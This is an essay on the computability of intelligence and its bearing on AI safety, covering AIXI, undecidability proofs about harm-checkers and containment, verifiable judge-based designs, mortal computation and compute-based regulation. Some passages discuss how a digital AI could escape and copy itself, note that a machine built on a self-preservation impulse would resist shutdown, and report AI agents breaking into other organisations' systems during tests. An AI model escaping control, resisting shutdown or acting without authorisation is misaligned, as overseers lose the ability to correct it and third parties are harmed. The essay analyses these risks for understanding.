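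By 2026 these systems could complete some tasks that take a skilled person hours. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI, measures a model's "50% time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that the model completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR reported horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025, though a correction in March reduced the figures for recent models by up to 20%. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, but it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

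ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. People can solve all of them. Around the benchmark's release in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.50%. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the ARC Prize Foundation reported two scores for that model on the same day: 62.7% with the foundation's standard software for connecting models to the games, and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view. The foundation treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models. But the higher score counts just as much for the argument from existing systems, because the additional software is also a program that people found.

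FrontierMath is a collection of difficult mathematical problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. When its hardest tier appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. Epoch later found errors in 42% of the problems across the collection and published a corrected version in June 2026. According to a September report by the Chinese news site QbitAI, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected hardest tier, then solved the only problem in that tier that no AI had yet solved.

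In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by a model it had not released, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warns that the results without such proofs could contain errors. For results with Lean proofs, mathematicians still have to confirm that the statement in Lean means the same as the one in the manuscript.

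### Contaminated and faulty tests

Landgrebe and Smith do not accept that rising scores show general intelligence. One of their main reasons is that test questions or answers can end up in a model's training data (contamination), so the model can answer correctly from memory. They cite a study in which researchers hid a wrong option from a multiple-choice question and some commercial models could guess it, which is hard to explain unless the models had seen the question before. A review of 55 studies found no consistently reliable way to detect contamination.

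Their main example is SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix real bugs in open-source software. By early 2026 the best models scored nearly 80% on SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 of its problems. In February OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified after auditing 138 problems that a strong model often failed. It found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that models from several companies could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory.

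Contamination inflates a model's score, while tests that reject correct solutions lower it. About 82 of the 500 problems were faulty, so even an excellent model that had never seen the solutions would probably have had trouble scoring much above 84%.

Leading models scored about 23% on SWE-bench Pro when it came out in 2025, although comparable models scored over 70% on SWE-bench Verified. SWE-bench Pro includes private software, which models are less likely to have seen in training. But as Landgrebe and Smith point out, its problems are also longer and harder, so nobody can tell from these two scores how much of the gap is due to contamination.

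They have similar doubts about other tests. AI models that grade answers tend to give longer ones higher scores, and some companies privately tested many versions of a model on a popular ranking site and published only the best result. They see all this as an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. They also argue that a fixed test can't show how well a model will perform when conditions change.

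These are good reasons to distrust any single test or small differences between scores. They are much weaker reasons to doubt that the systems have the abilities at all. Landgrebe and Smith agree that the faults in SWE-bench Verified do "not show that capability is absent", and in a note they describe language models as very effective for software engineering if people carefully review the output. But a program that works only when an engineer carefully reviews its output does not show that the engineer's part is computable.

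Contamination may explain how a model fixes a well-known software fault, since the model could have memorised the fix, but it can't explain a proof that nobody had written before. If mathematicians confirm that even a few of OpenAI's manuscripts contain correct and original theorems, a program has produced results that were not in its training data.

Landgrebe and Smith predict that machines will fail on better tests because they cannot cope with "token sequences that are absent from their training material" (tokens are the short pieces of text that language models process). Taken literally, this claim is already false, because most long conversations contain sequences of words that nobody has written before, and language models respond sensibly to many of them. If the prediction means that models will fail in completely new kinds of situation, ARC-AGI-3 is a reasonable but limited test of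 it, and the score of 62.7% is evidence against it.

### Which abilities the evidence covers

The results show that people can find programs that complete some software tasks that take a skilled person many hours, learn the rules of unfamiliar games, and solve very hard mathematical problems with known answers. If the Lean proofs are what they appear to be, programs can also discover new theorems. None of these achievements requires anything incomputable, even if mathematical insight as Penrose understands it does. Van Rooij and colleagues may still be right that the systems are poor models of human thought, since a program can achieve the same goal in a very different way from a person.

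The evidence does not show that people can find programs for everything humans do. A 50% time horizon of 16 hours means that the model fails half of the tasks of that length. If a project required ten such tasks in a row to succeed, and the model could not notice and correct its failures, it would complete the project about once in a thousand attempts. Tests also favour tasks that have a clear result and that researchers can repeat many times, which they cannot do with bringing up a child or keeping a tea company in business for 30 years.

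Successes can't settle the matter completely, because there are always abilities that nobody has tested. But they can rule out particular candidates for an ability that no program could have. A critic who proposes another candidate needs a reason beyond the fact that no system has the ability yet. In the spring of 2026, a critic could have chosen the ability to work out the rules of a new game, but by September a system had that ability.

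## Proved limits on perfect agents and on general safety checks

Mathematicians have proved that no program can be a perfect agent, in a sense defined by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, and that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will harm people. Neither proof refutes the computability premise, since as far as anyone knows people can't do these things either.

### Solomonoff induction

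Hutter's agent is based on a method for predicting sequences that Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. Suppose a universal Turing machine reads its program one bit at a time, and someone chooses the bits by tossing a coin. A particular program of 10 bits then comes up with probability 2⁻¹⁰, so short programs are much more likely than long ones. The weight of a string *x* is the probability that the machine's output begins with *x*:

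*M*(*x*) = Σₚ 2⁻ˡ⁽ᵖ⁾,

where the sum covers every program *p* whose output begins with *x*, and *l*(*p*) is the length of *p* in bits. (If a program already prints *x*, longer versions of it with extra bits on the end do not count separately.) Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, presents the formula as a precise form of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations.

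After seeing *x*, the method predicts that the next bit will be 1 with probability *M*(*x*1)/*M*(*x*). This works well if some program generates the sequence. Suppose the shortest such program has 1,000 bits. It contributes 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ to the weight of every opening stretch of the sequence, so the weight never falls below 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Each time the method gives the true next bit a probability of one half or less, the weight at least halves. This can therefore happen at most 1,000 times, however long the sequence runs. Solomonoff proved that if the sequence is partly random, the predictions approach the true probabilities, provided that those are computable.

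Leike and Hutter (2015) explain in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* that the same reasoning shows the method itself is uncomputable. Suppose a program could calculate the method's predictions. Another program could then use it to print a sequence, with a 0 whenever the method gives 1 a probability above one half, and a 1 otherwise. The weight the method gives this sequence would at least halve at every step and so approach zero. But a program of fixed length prints the sequence, so its weight cannot fall below a fixed positive number.

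A computer can still approach *M*(*x*) by running all programs side by side and adding 2⁻ˡ⁽ᵖ⁾ whenever one finishes printing *x*. The total rises towards *M*(*x*), but nobody can tell how far it still has to rise, because a program that has printed nothing for a year might yet print *x*.

### AIXI

Solomonoff's method only predicts. In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), Hutter extended it to an agent called AIXI. On each turn *k*, the agent takes an action *aₖ* and receives an observation and a reward *rₖ*, written together as *eₖ*. AIXI's action is

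*aₖ* = arg max Σ … max Σ (*rₖ* + … + *rₘ*) Σₚ 2⁻ˡ⁽ᵖ⁾,

where turn *m* is the last in its life. The maximums and sums before the bracket alternate, one pair for each remaining turn: a maximum over possible actions, then a sum over what the agent might observe and receive. "Arg max" means the action that makes everything to its right as large as possible. The last sum covers every program that would respond to the whole series of actions with that series of observations and rewards. AIXI therefore considers every program that fits its history, gives more weight to shorter ones, and plans on the assumption that it will also choose the best action on every later turn.

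For example, suppose AIXI has one turn left and only two programs fit its history. A 10-bit program predicts £1 in the left-hand box and nothing in the right-hand box. A 12-bit program predicts £3 in the right-hand box and nothing in the left-hand box. The shorter program has four times the weight, so the left-hand box is worth 4/5 × £1 = 80p on average and the right-hand box 1/5 × £3 = 60p. AIXI therefore opens the left-hand box.

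Hutter argued that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible, but even AIXI cannot do well in every environment. In one of his examples, the agent's first action leads either to "heaven", with a reward on every later turn, or to "hell", with none. Two environments differ in which action leads where, and the agent does not know which one it is in, so any first action leads to hell in one of them.

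The word "unbiased" is also a problem, because the choice of universal machine determines which programs are short. Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, cites Leike and Hutter's result that AIXI is the most intelligent agent only if intelligence is measured with the same universal machine that AIXI uses. For pure prediction, a different machine adds only a limited number of errors. But an agent that starts out expecting unfamiliar actions to lead to disaster may never try them, and so never learn that it was wrong.

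### How far AIXI is from computable

Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *On the Computability of AIXI* that AIXI is uncomputable whichever universal machine it uses. If a program could calculate AIXI's actions, there would be a computable environment that runs this program, gives no reward as long as the agent does what the program prescribes, and gives a reward of 1 on every turn after the agent first deviates. Because this environment is computable, AIXI gives it some positive weight *w*. After enough turns without a reward, AIXI expects less than *w* per turn from continuing to follow the program. Deviating would bring an expected reward of at least *w* per turn, so AIXI would deviate, which contradicts the assumption that the program calculates its actions.

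Some uncomputable functions are further from being computable than others. A function is limit computable if a program can keep revising its answer so that it approaches the right one, even if nobody can tell how close it has come. For example, a program can list "program *n* never stops" for every *n* and cross out its mistakes. Leike and Hutter argue that a theoretical ideal of intelligence should be at least limit computable, because an ordinary computer can't approach anything beyond that. They found two obstacles to meeting this requirement.

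One difficulty is that two actions may have exactly the same expected reward. A program that calculates the two values to more and more digits can never rule out a difference in later digits, and may keep switching between the two actions. The problem disappears if the agent only has to choose an action whose expected reward is within some small margin ε of the best.

The other obstacle affects agents with an unlimited life, because Hutter's original definition for these agents counts only rewards in histories that go on for ever. Suppose one action brings a reward of 1 and then the environment ends, while another brings a reward of 0.01 and then the environment continues for ever with no further reward. Under the original definition, AIXI chooses 0.01. Leike and Hutter count all rewards instead, so AIXI makes the sensible choice of 1. This also makes the calculation easier, since a program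 no longer has to find out which histories go on for ever.

The table shows what they proved to be sufficient for each version.

| Agent | To find the best action | To come within ε of the best |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI, for any given lifetime | Limit computable with a halting oracle | Limit computable |
| AIXI, unlimited life, original definition | Limit computable with a stronger oracle | Limit computable with a halting oracle |
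| AIXI, unlimited life, corrected definition | Limit computable with a halting oracle | Limit computable |
| An agent designed for one known computable environment | Limit computable | Computable |

The stronger oracle decides halting for machines that have a halting oracle. For some universal machines, even the near-optimal AIXI is not computable, so the entry "limit computable" cannot be improved in general. One can stop the approximating program at any time and use its current answer, but Hutter warns that it converges extremely slowly.

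*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a different limit-computable agent, which explores more than AIXI does. In every environment of the kind these theories allow, its average performance approaches the best that is still attainable. An agent that has entered hell therefore meets this standard even by doing nothing.

### Capable agents that are not perfect

No one has shown that people come anywhere near AIXI, and a computable agent could be much worse than AIXI but still much better than people. These theorems therefore don't show that computers will always fall short of real intelligence.

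As the last row of the table shows, for any one computable environment that never ends abruptly, some computable agent comes as close as desired to the best possible performance. The same is true of any finite list of such environments, because an environment chosen at random from the list is itself computable. A computable agent could therefore be nearly perfect, on average, across thousands of different tasks. However, the proof doesn't give a practical way to build such an agent, and the calculation might be intractable.

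Leike and Hutter also point out that AIXI is computable for any one fixed lifetime, because a finite table can list everything an agent with a limited life would do. But no program can produce the right table for every lifetime.

The environment that defeats a computable agent is also very unusual, because it has to predict the agent's action and reward a different one. Like each question in Lucas's argument, it works against one particular machine. A tea market does not contain a copy of each merchant with which to predict their choices. A rival who obtained an AI system's program might exploit the system in this way, but a rival who could simulate a human merchant's brain might do the same to the merchant.

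### The cost of AIXItl

Hutter also described a computable version, AIXItl, which is the best of all programs up to a chosen length *l* that take at most *t* steps per turn, subject to a condition about proofs. Each candidate program has to suggest an action and estimate the future reward it will bring. Candidates could win by exaggerating, so AIXItl accepts only those with a proof that they never do. It works as follows:

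1. Go through every possible proof of up to *n* bits, and keep each program that one of them shows never to exaggerate.
2. Discard the programs that are longer than *l* bits.
3. On each turn, run all the remaining programs for *t* steps.
4. Take the action suggested by the program with the highest estimate.

Hutter proves that AIXItl always acts on an estimate at least as high as that of any program within these limits. AIXItl's own program is short, but its first step takes time proportional to *n*² · 2ⁿ, where *n* is the limit on the length of proofs, and each turn after that takes time proportional to 2ˡ · *t*. If *l* is only 1,000 bits, about 125 typed characters, 2ˡ is about 10³⁰¹. The first step would take even longer, because *n* would normally have to be much larger than *l*.

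AIXItl also has weaknesses that faster hardware would not fix. If a program chose excellent actions but could prove little about them, AIXItl would reject it in favour of a worse program with better proofs. AIXItl may also switch to a different program in the middle of a plan. Hutter compares this to taking over someone else's game of chess, which is usually very difficult.

A competent programmer could write AIXItl without knowing anything about how people think, and if any short program can outperform people and prove its estimates, AIXItl can too. But nobody could run it, so the fact that it is easy to write may mean little. AIXItl is also not evidence for the computability premise, because it can match a superhuman program only if one exists. Hutter assumes that a powerful enough computer can behave intelligently, calls this assumption "the very basis of AI", and refers readers who disagree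 to Lucas and Penrose.

### Uncomputable environments

Solomonoff's method and AIXI both assume that the environment is computable, or nearly so. It may involve chance, but a program must at least be able to approximate its probabilities from below. If this assumption is false, the methods may still work, but their guarantees no longer apply.

No program can predict every move of the imaginary particle whose *n*th move depends on whether program *n* stops. Solomonoff's method would still do very well, which is possible because it is itself uncomputable. A short program can print the first million moves if it contains the number of programs among the first million that ever stop, which takes about 20 bits. It runs all million programs side by side until that many have stopped, and the others never will. Solomonoff's method would therefore favour the wrong direction at most a few dozen times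 in those million moves, plus a fixed number of times that depends on the universal machine.

A different uncomputable environment would make the method's predictions wrong at every step. With a halting oracle, an environment could compute each prediction and then produce the outcome to which the method gave a lower probability. The method would then do worse than guessing by coin toss. A world that contains a second AIXI also violates the assumption that the environment is computable, because AIXI's actions are uncomputable.

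Hutter thinks the part of the world that matters to people seems mainly computable. He takes more seriously the possibility that evolution has stored something extremely useful in human genes. The first *n* binary digits of a number known as Ω are enough to determine whether each program of up to *n* bits stops. If genes contained something like a thousand of these digits, people might have an advantage that no researcher could derive from first principles. A program could contain the same digits, so human behaviour could still be computable, even if the program were very hard to find. In that case, Hutter suggests copying the information from people's genes or brains.

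### A general test for harm

The other theorems concern safety. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) considers a machine that runs a program *R* on an input *D* that describes the state of the world. The paper calls the machine containable if some control strategy stops it whenever *R* would harm people and otherwise lets it run. This requires a harm-checker, a program that correctly reports, for any *R* and *D*, whether *R* will cause harm.

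To prove that there is no such checker, they define a program called HaltHarm. Given the text of any program *T* and an input *I*, it does two things:

1. It runs *T* on *I*, with no connection to the outside world.
2. If *T* stops, it carries out an action that harms people.

HaltHarm harms people if and only if *T* stops. A perfect harm-checker would therefore also be a perfect halting-checker, which cannot exist. This is the same reduction as for the program that prints a star just before it stops, with harm in place of the star.

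The proof by Alfonseca and colleagues is correct, but it establishes less than the paper's title claims. Their definition of containment requires the control strategy to let every harmless program run. A more cautious checker could approve only programs it has proved harmless. If the proofs rest on true assumptions, this checker never approves a harmful program. Alfonseca and colleagues say that the best anyone can hope for is a small but positive error rate, but all the errors could be rejections of harmless programs.

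For example, suppose a program runs the cautious checker on its own text, harms people if the checker approves it, and otherwise does nothing. The checker cannot approve the program, because approval would make it harmful and so there is no correct proof that it is harmless if approved. The program therefore does nothing, which means the checker has blocked a harmless program, but nobody is hurt.

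The proof also depends on having no time limit. HaltHarm might run *T* for a trillion years before it does anything. Whether a program will harm anyone in the next hundred years is decidable if its surroundings can be simulated too, because the computer takes only finitely many steps in that time. For most programs, though, the simulation would require an impractical amount of computation, because it would have to include the people.

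Alfonseca and colleagues apply their theorem to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent machine could simulate any program on any input, which a laptop with enough memory can also do. They acknowledge that people run billions of programs every day without proof that none will start a nuclear war, and that this causes no trouble in practice, but they doubt that people could be as confident about a superintelligence. Their doubt is reasonable, but it is based on the machine's abilities rather than the theorem, which applies equally to ordinary software such as word processors.

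To illustrate how hard it is to predict even tiny programs, Alfonseca and colleagues discuss "busy beavers", the machines that write the most symbols on a blank tape before stopping, among all machines with the same number of states. The five-state champion at the time ran for 47,176,870 steps, and about 40 other five-state machines probably ran for ever, but nobody had proved it. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled every remaining case and confirmed the champion with a computer-checked proof. The general problem of whether a machine stops is undecidable, but after decades of work people solved it for five-state machines, which have only ten rules. With six states, the record was already over 10³⁶⁵³⁴ steps when Alfonseca and colleagues wrote.

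### Rice's theorem

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved a much more general result about properties of what programs compute, such as "prints 7 when given 3". If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether that program has it.

The proof follows the same pattern as the one for HaltHarm. Suppose that a program that runs for ever without printing anything lacks the property, and that some program *Q* has it. For any *T* and *I*, we can build a new program that first runs *T* on *I* and then behaves like *Q*. The new program has the property if *T* stops and lacks it if *T* runs for ever. A perfect checker for the property would therefore solve the halting problem. If the program that runs for ever without printing has the property, the same argument works for the property's negation.

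Alfonseca and colleagues state the theorem too broadly, as applying to every property that some Turing machines have and others lack. Having more than ten rules is such a property, but anyone can check it by counting. They also infer that people may not know when superintelligent machines have arrived, because no program can recognise superintelligence in every case. But chess players can notice that a program keeps beating the world champion without having a general method for classifying all programs.

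Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, argues that Rice's theorem cannot in general settle whether arbitrary machines have a given trait, so it may be logically possible to decide whether they are intelligent, moral or contained. This caution is reasonable, because whether a machine harms people depends on its speed and what it is connected to, as well as the function it computes. However, the HaltHarm proof does not use Rice's theorem, so it is still a valid argument about the set of all programs.

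### Systems that people can verify

Engineers do not have to accept arbitrary programs, and they already prove that some safety-critical software works correctly, for example in train scheduling. Alfonseca and colleagues dismiss this approach for superintelligence because it works only for restricted programs and inputs, whereas a superintelligence would be written in a general-purpose language and take in the state of the world. But people can also write very predictable programs in a general-purpose language. A stronger objection is that a system clever enough to stop epidemics may not be so predictable.

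Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept that no program can decide whether an arbitrary AI system meets a given standard. They conclude that engineers should build systems from parts and operations that provably meet the standard, combined so that the whole system provably meets it too. Engineers would then never have to check an arbitrary system afterwards. Infinitely many systems can be built this way.

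They represent the standard by a "judge", a program that looks at an input and an output and either approves or rejects the output. An ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of additions and multiplications, so it always stops. If its input has *L* bits, all 2ᴸ inputs could in principle be checked, but even a black-and-white picture of 28 by 28 dots would require about 10²³⁶ checks. It takes far less computation to run the judge on each output the network produces and replace any rejected output with a harmless one prepared in advance. The combined system then always satisfies the judge, although it may be less useful.

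An agent that runs a network in a loop might never stop. Melo and colleagues propose a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a fixed number of steps. They suggest a limit of around 2⁸⁰ steps, and about 32 final states for human specialists to examine.

They also write that guaranteeing that a system stops makes its other properties decidable. This is true of their networks, which have inputs of a fixed size, but not of programs in general. For example, a program could take any whole number *n*, run *T* for *n* steps, and do harm if *T* has stopped by then. This program always stops, but a checker that could tell whether it does harm for at least one *n* would solve the halting problem. Engineers therefore need to limit the inputs as well as the running time.

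Writing the judge is a harder problem, as Melo and colleagues acknowledge. A judge that examines one message at a time might approve a hundred messages that are each harmless alone but together persuade someone to hand over a password. A proof that the system satisfies such a judge would give very little assurance of safety.

Real computers have finite memory, so one could decide whether a computer ever stops by running it until it either stops or returns to an earlier state. Melo and colleagues object that this requires a much bigger computer, which would then need checking too, and so on. Checking every state does have this drawback, but a proof can avoid it. For example, a few sentences are enough to prove that the six-rule adding machine works for all numbers, including ones too large to write down.

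### Checkers and machines with oracles

The machines and checkers discussed so far have all been ordinary computers. If the computability premise is false and people build machines that exceed computation, equally powerful checkers still could not detect every harmful machine.

Let *O* be any oracle, and allow programs to include the instruction "ask *O*". These programs are still finite texts, so one of them can take the text of another as input. Suppose one of them, the checker, could determine whether any of these programs stops on a given input. We could then build Contrary from the checker, as in the ordinary halting proof. Contrary contains the checker and can use the same instruction, so it is one of the programs the checker should get right. But Contrary does the opposite of what the checker predicts, so the checker is wrong about it.

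The proof does not depend on which questions *O* answers, so a more powerful oracle would not change the result. The same is true of HaltHarm. If *T* can query *O*, a perfect harm-checker for programs that can query *O* could be used to decide which of them stop, and no program that can query *O* can do that.

A checker can succeed if it is stronger than the machines it checks. A checker with a halting oracle could test an ordinary program for harm with one query. It would rewrite the program to halt only when about to do harm, then use the oracle to find out whether the new version ever halts. But it could not do this for every machine that also has a halting oracle.

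| Machines to check | Ordinary checker | Checker with a halting oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary computers | Fails on some | Can be right about all |
| Machines with a halting oracle | Fails on some | Fails on some |

The argument applies even to a person whose mind can solve problems no computer can, if the machine can consult her. Suppose she can always tell whether an ordinary program will do harm. Engineers then build a machine that telephones her, asks whether it will do harm, and does the opposite of what she says. This machine is not an ordinary program, because it can use her as an oracle, and any answer she gives about it will be wrong. She can avoid being wrong by refusing to answer, but then there is a machine she has not judged. Without the telephone line, the machine would be an ordinary program, and she could judge it correctly.

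## What changes for AI safety if the premise fails

If the computability premise is false, people have an advantage that no program can match. The advantage might come from a physical process that engineers could build into a machine, or from something that nobody could build. The premise could also be true but make little difference, because every suitable program needs too many resources to run or is too hard to find. Each possibility would affect a different part of the argument that AI poses an existential risk.

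### Uncomputable machines that people can build

Penrose thinks that the brain uses an uncomputable physical process. Chalmers replies that his own argument does not require AI to be computational. If brains use such a process, people might build artificial systems that use it too. The emulation argument would then need a different second step, because engineers would have to build something that works like a brain instead of simulating one. An artificial heart likewise has to pump real blood, since a simulation of pumping would not keep anyone alive. The evolution argument would not need to change, since none of its steps involves computers.

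The claim that human-level AI will arrive soon would be much weaker. Engineers know how to make faster chips and train larger networks, but nobody has identified an uncomputable process in the brain, let alone built one into a device. Progress in ordinary AI would therefore be poor evidence about when a machine will fully match human intelligence.

Ordinary AI might speed up the discovery, though. Bringsjord argued that a Turing machine can never create something that computes more than a Turing machine can. Chalmers replied that this holds only if the AI is limited to its own internal resources and to digital inputs and outputs. An AI system that controlled a laboratory could observe uncomputable processes and issue a computable series of commands to assemble a more powerful machine.

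It is less clear that people could soon build machines of this kind that were more intelligent than any human. Chalmers bases that step on "extendible methods", which people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. He notes that biological reproduction is not obviously extendible, since doing it better doesn't produce more intelligent children. Engineers who copied the brain's uncomputable process without understanding it might also be stuck near the human level. Chalmers expects that such a method would help people find an extendible one, partly because emulated brains could run on faster hardware. But a machine that depends on a physical process can't run faster than the process does. Engineers could still connect many such machines and give them digital memories and calculators, which might take them beyond the human level.

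The other steps of the argument would be unaffected. A machine could have goals that conflict with human survival, and people might be unable to stop it, whether or not a computer could calculate what it does.

### Losing the ability to copy

A present-day AI system consists of a program and the numbers it learned in training, called weights. Anyone who has the files can run the same system on any suitable computer. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the researchers who trained the 2012 ImageNet program, calls such knowledge immortal, because "The knowledge does not die when the hardware dies". *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (2024), which quotes this remark, explains that this is possible because each type of processor has a standard set of instructions, which every chip of that type carries out in the same way, even if manufacturers build the chips differently. A computation is "mortal" if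 no such standard defines it.

*Mortal Computation* (2023) defines a mortal computer as one whose software is designed together with its hardware and means nothing without it. Engineers might choose such hardware because it is cheap to run. According to *A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning* (2024), large savings require using the natural physics of a chip directly instead of imitating it with digital arithmetic. But manufacturing leaves small differences between chips, and a network that learns on one chip adapts to its peculiarities, so what it has learned may be of little use on another.

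A mortal chip could still be computable, because a digital computer might be able to simulate it, although the simulation would use much more energy. An uncomputable machine could also be easy to copy. For example, a factory could make identical boxes that answer halting questions, and people could plug them into ordinary computers. But a machine of the kind Penrose's theory suggests would probably be mortal, because its behaviour would depend on quantum states, and quantum mechanics does not allow exact copies of unknown quantum states.

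If nobody could copy the most capable machines, some dangers would shrink. A digital system that escaped from its developers could copy itself to thousands of other computers, but a mortal machine could not leave its hardware, and destroying the hardware would destroy the system. The number of machines would also grow more slowly, because a company that had trained one to buy tea would have to train the next from the beginning or have the first teach it, as people teach each other.

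However, researchers would lose the ability to repeat tests on exact copies, which is one of their best tools. They can save a digital system, ask it a question, restore it to its saved state, change one word and ask again, thousands of times, using an exact copy of the system that customers will use. Testing a mortal machine might permanently change it, and the result would be only indirect evidence about other machines of the same type. If 300 randomly chosen machines all passed a test, researchers could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of that type would fail, but if a million were in use, this would still allow for almost 10,000 failures. With a million exact digital copies, one test shows how all of them would respond to the same input, at least if they use the same random numbers. However, any fault that the test misses is also in every copy.

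A mortal machine could also be harder to switch off. *Mortal Computation* traces all of an agent's behaviour to an impulse to preserve itself. A machine built on this principle would have a reason to resist being switched off. A digital system with the same impulse might resist less if it had a backup.

AI would probably be safer overall if machines could not be copied, because people would have more time to react after the first machine did something harmful. But they would know less about each machine before using it.

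### Rules based on computing power

Some laws use the amount of computation as a rough measure of how dangerous an AI system might be. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. This threshold is convenient because developers can estimate the number before training starts. But an uncomputable machine might perform hardly any arithmetic, so it could stay far below the limit however capable it was. Legislators also could not convert its activity into an equivalent number of operations, because no number of operations would produce the same result.

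Controls on chips would have the same gap. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025) notes that large AI models need special chips that are scarce and extremely difficult to make, and that there are promising proposals for monitoring them. Whether governments could control uncomputable machines similarly would depend on what the machines were made of. Inspectors would find it much easier to detect machines that each needed a rare material or an enormous refrigerator than machines that people could grow from ordinary cells, which are full of microtubules.

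Rules based on what a system can do, rather than how much computation went into it, would still apply, although the tests would be less informative for mortal machines. Existing limits on computation would also remain useful for ordinary AI, which people would presumably keep using. Regulators would mainly have to avoid treating little computation as proof that a system is harmless.

### Dangerous machines that do not match people

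If the human advantage depends on something nobody can build, no AI system could do everything people do, and predictions that AI will overtake people at every task would be false. Chalmers accepts that human-level AI may be impossible if, for example, the brain depends on a non-physical mind that nobody can emulate or create artificially. AI could still be dangerous, because a machine may need only some human abilities to do enormous damage.

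The cognitive scientist J. Mark Bishop holds a view of this kind in *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI*. He relies on Penrose's argument, Searle's Chinese room and his own argument, called Dancing with Pixies. The last of these starts from the series of physical states that a rock passes through over any limited period. One can pair these states, one by one, with the states of a computer running a particular program on a particular input. Bishop argues that if running the program were enough to make the computer conscious, the rock would be conscious too. He finds this absurd and concludes that no program can produce consciousness. Neither this argument nor Searle's is about behaviour, so only Penrose's could give Bishop a reason to reject the computability premise.

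Bishop concludes that a "humanity gap" will always remain. Computers will keep improving at many tasks, but a person working with an AI system will always be more powerful than that system alone. He therefore does not expect a singularity, but he still thinks AI threatens human existence because of what he calls "Artificial Stupidity".

In one of his examples, two programs were selling the same book about flies on Amazon in 2011. One set its price slightly below the other's, and the other set its price about 27% above the first's. Each round of changes therefore raised both prices by about a quarter, until one copy was listed at about $23.7 million. Neither program was intelligent or had a goal that conflicted with anybody's survival.

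Bishop worries that weapons could get out of control in a similar way. In 2010 South Korea installed robots armed with machine guns near its border with North Korea. People in a nearby command centre operated them, but Bishop imagines both countries having unsupervised robots, so that a small border incident could escalate into a nuclear war. He also quotes an example from Human Rights Watch in which two children are playing with toy guns near a soldier, and their frightened mother runs towards them, shouting at them to stop. A human soldier would probably understand, but a robot might mistake them for two armed people and a third charging at it.

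In the toy-gun example, the robot is dangerous because it lacks a human ability. If nobody can build that ability into a robot, armed robots will keep making such mistakes, however much computing power they have. This particular danger would therefore be worse if the computability premise were false.

Bishop's examples don't support his statement that existing AI poses an existential threat, since even a nuclear war in Korea might not permanently destroy humanity's prospects. A better description is the philosopher Toby Ord's term "existential risk factor", which *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) applies to AI. A risk factor, such as autonomous weapons, makes an existential catastrophe more likely, or makes people less able to respond to one, without necessarily being such a catastrophe itself.

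Bishop also argues that a robot without understanding or goals of its own would not try to subjugate people unless an engineer had programmed it to. But a system can do things its designers never intended, whether or not it has goals in Bishop's sense. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems without authorisation during tests. These break-ins were far less serious than subjugating people, but they show that unauthorised and harmful behaviour does not require any ability that computers lack.

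If an AI system lacked some necessary ability, people could supply it. On Bishop's own view, a terrorist or dictator working with AI would be more powerful than the AI alone. An AI system could also pay people to do the parts of a plan it could not do itself, as a company hires a lawyer. The humanity gap therefore does little to reduce the risk of misuse.

An intelligence explosion might still be possible in a restricted form. Chalmers restates his argument without the word "intelligence", using two specific abilities, G and H. G amplifies itself, in that systems with more of it are proportionately better at creating systems with even more. H is an ability that people care about, and large enough increases in G always bring some increase in H. Programming might be an example of G, and H could be some kind of scientific reasoning or the ability to create weapons. If programming is computable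 and people can build systems that are better at it than they are, programming ability could grow very quickly, and other abilities could grow as a result. Abilities that required the missing human element would not grow this way, but nobody has shown that designing weapons requires it.

### Flint's argument from human power

The AI safety researcher Alex Flint, in *AI Risk for Epistemic Minimalists*, tries to argue for concern about AI without assuming anything about agency, goals or intelligence. His argument runs roughly as follows:

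1. A system is powerful if small changes to it would have much larger effects on the future of life on Earth. Governments, courts and financial markets are examples.
2. Every powerful system so far has needed people as parts.
3. AI may soon allow people to build powerful systems that do not need people as parts.
4. People steadily improve the things they can experiment on, and they have not been able to experiment on human minds in this way. They could improve every part of the new systems, which would therefore become more powerful over years or decades.
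5. People usually put powerful systems to work for their own goals, so human power would grow quickly, at least for a while.
6. Human power has grown greatly over the past few thousand years, and existential risk has grown as a result.
7. So, by default, AI will increase existential risk.

Flint uses "parts" in a broad sense. Google's search engine answers each query without human help, but it would soon stop working if nobody maintained its data centres and power supply. The Curiosity rover on Mars can do some things without people, but it affects the future only through the people who use its data.

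The argument is unusual because the danger comes from people gaining power, whether or not they later lose it to machines. Flint compares humanity to a teenager who suddenly becomes immensely rich and can rebuild the physical world at will. Giving a teenager that much power would probably go badly, even if everything the teenager owned worked as intended.

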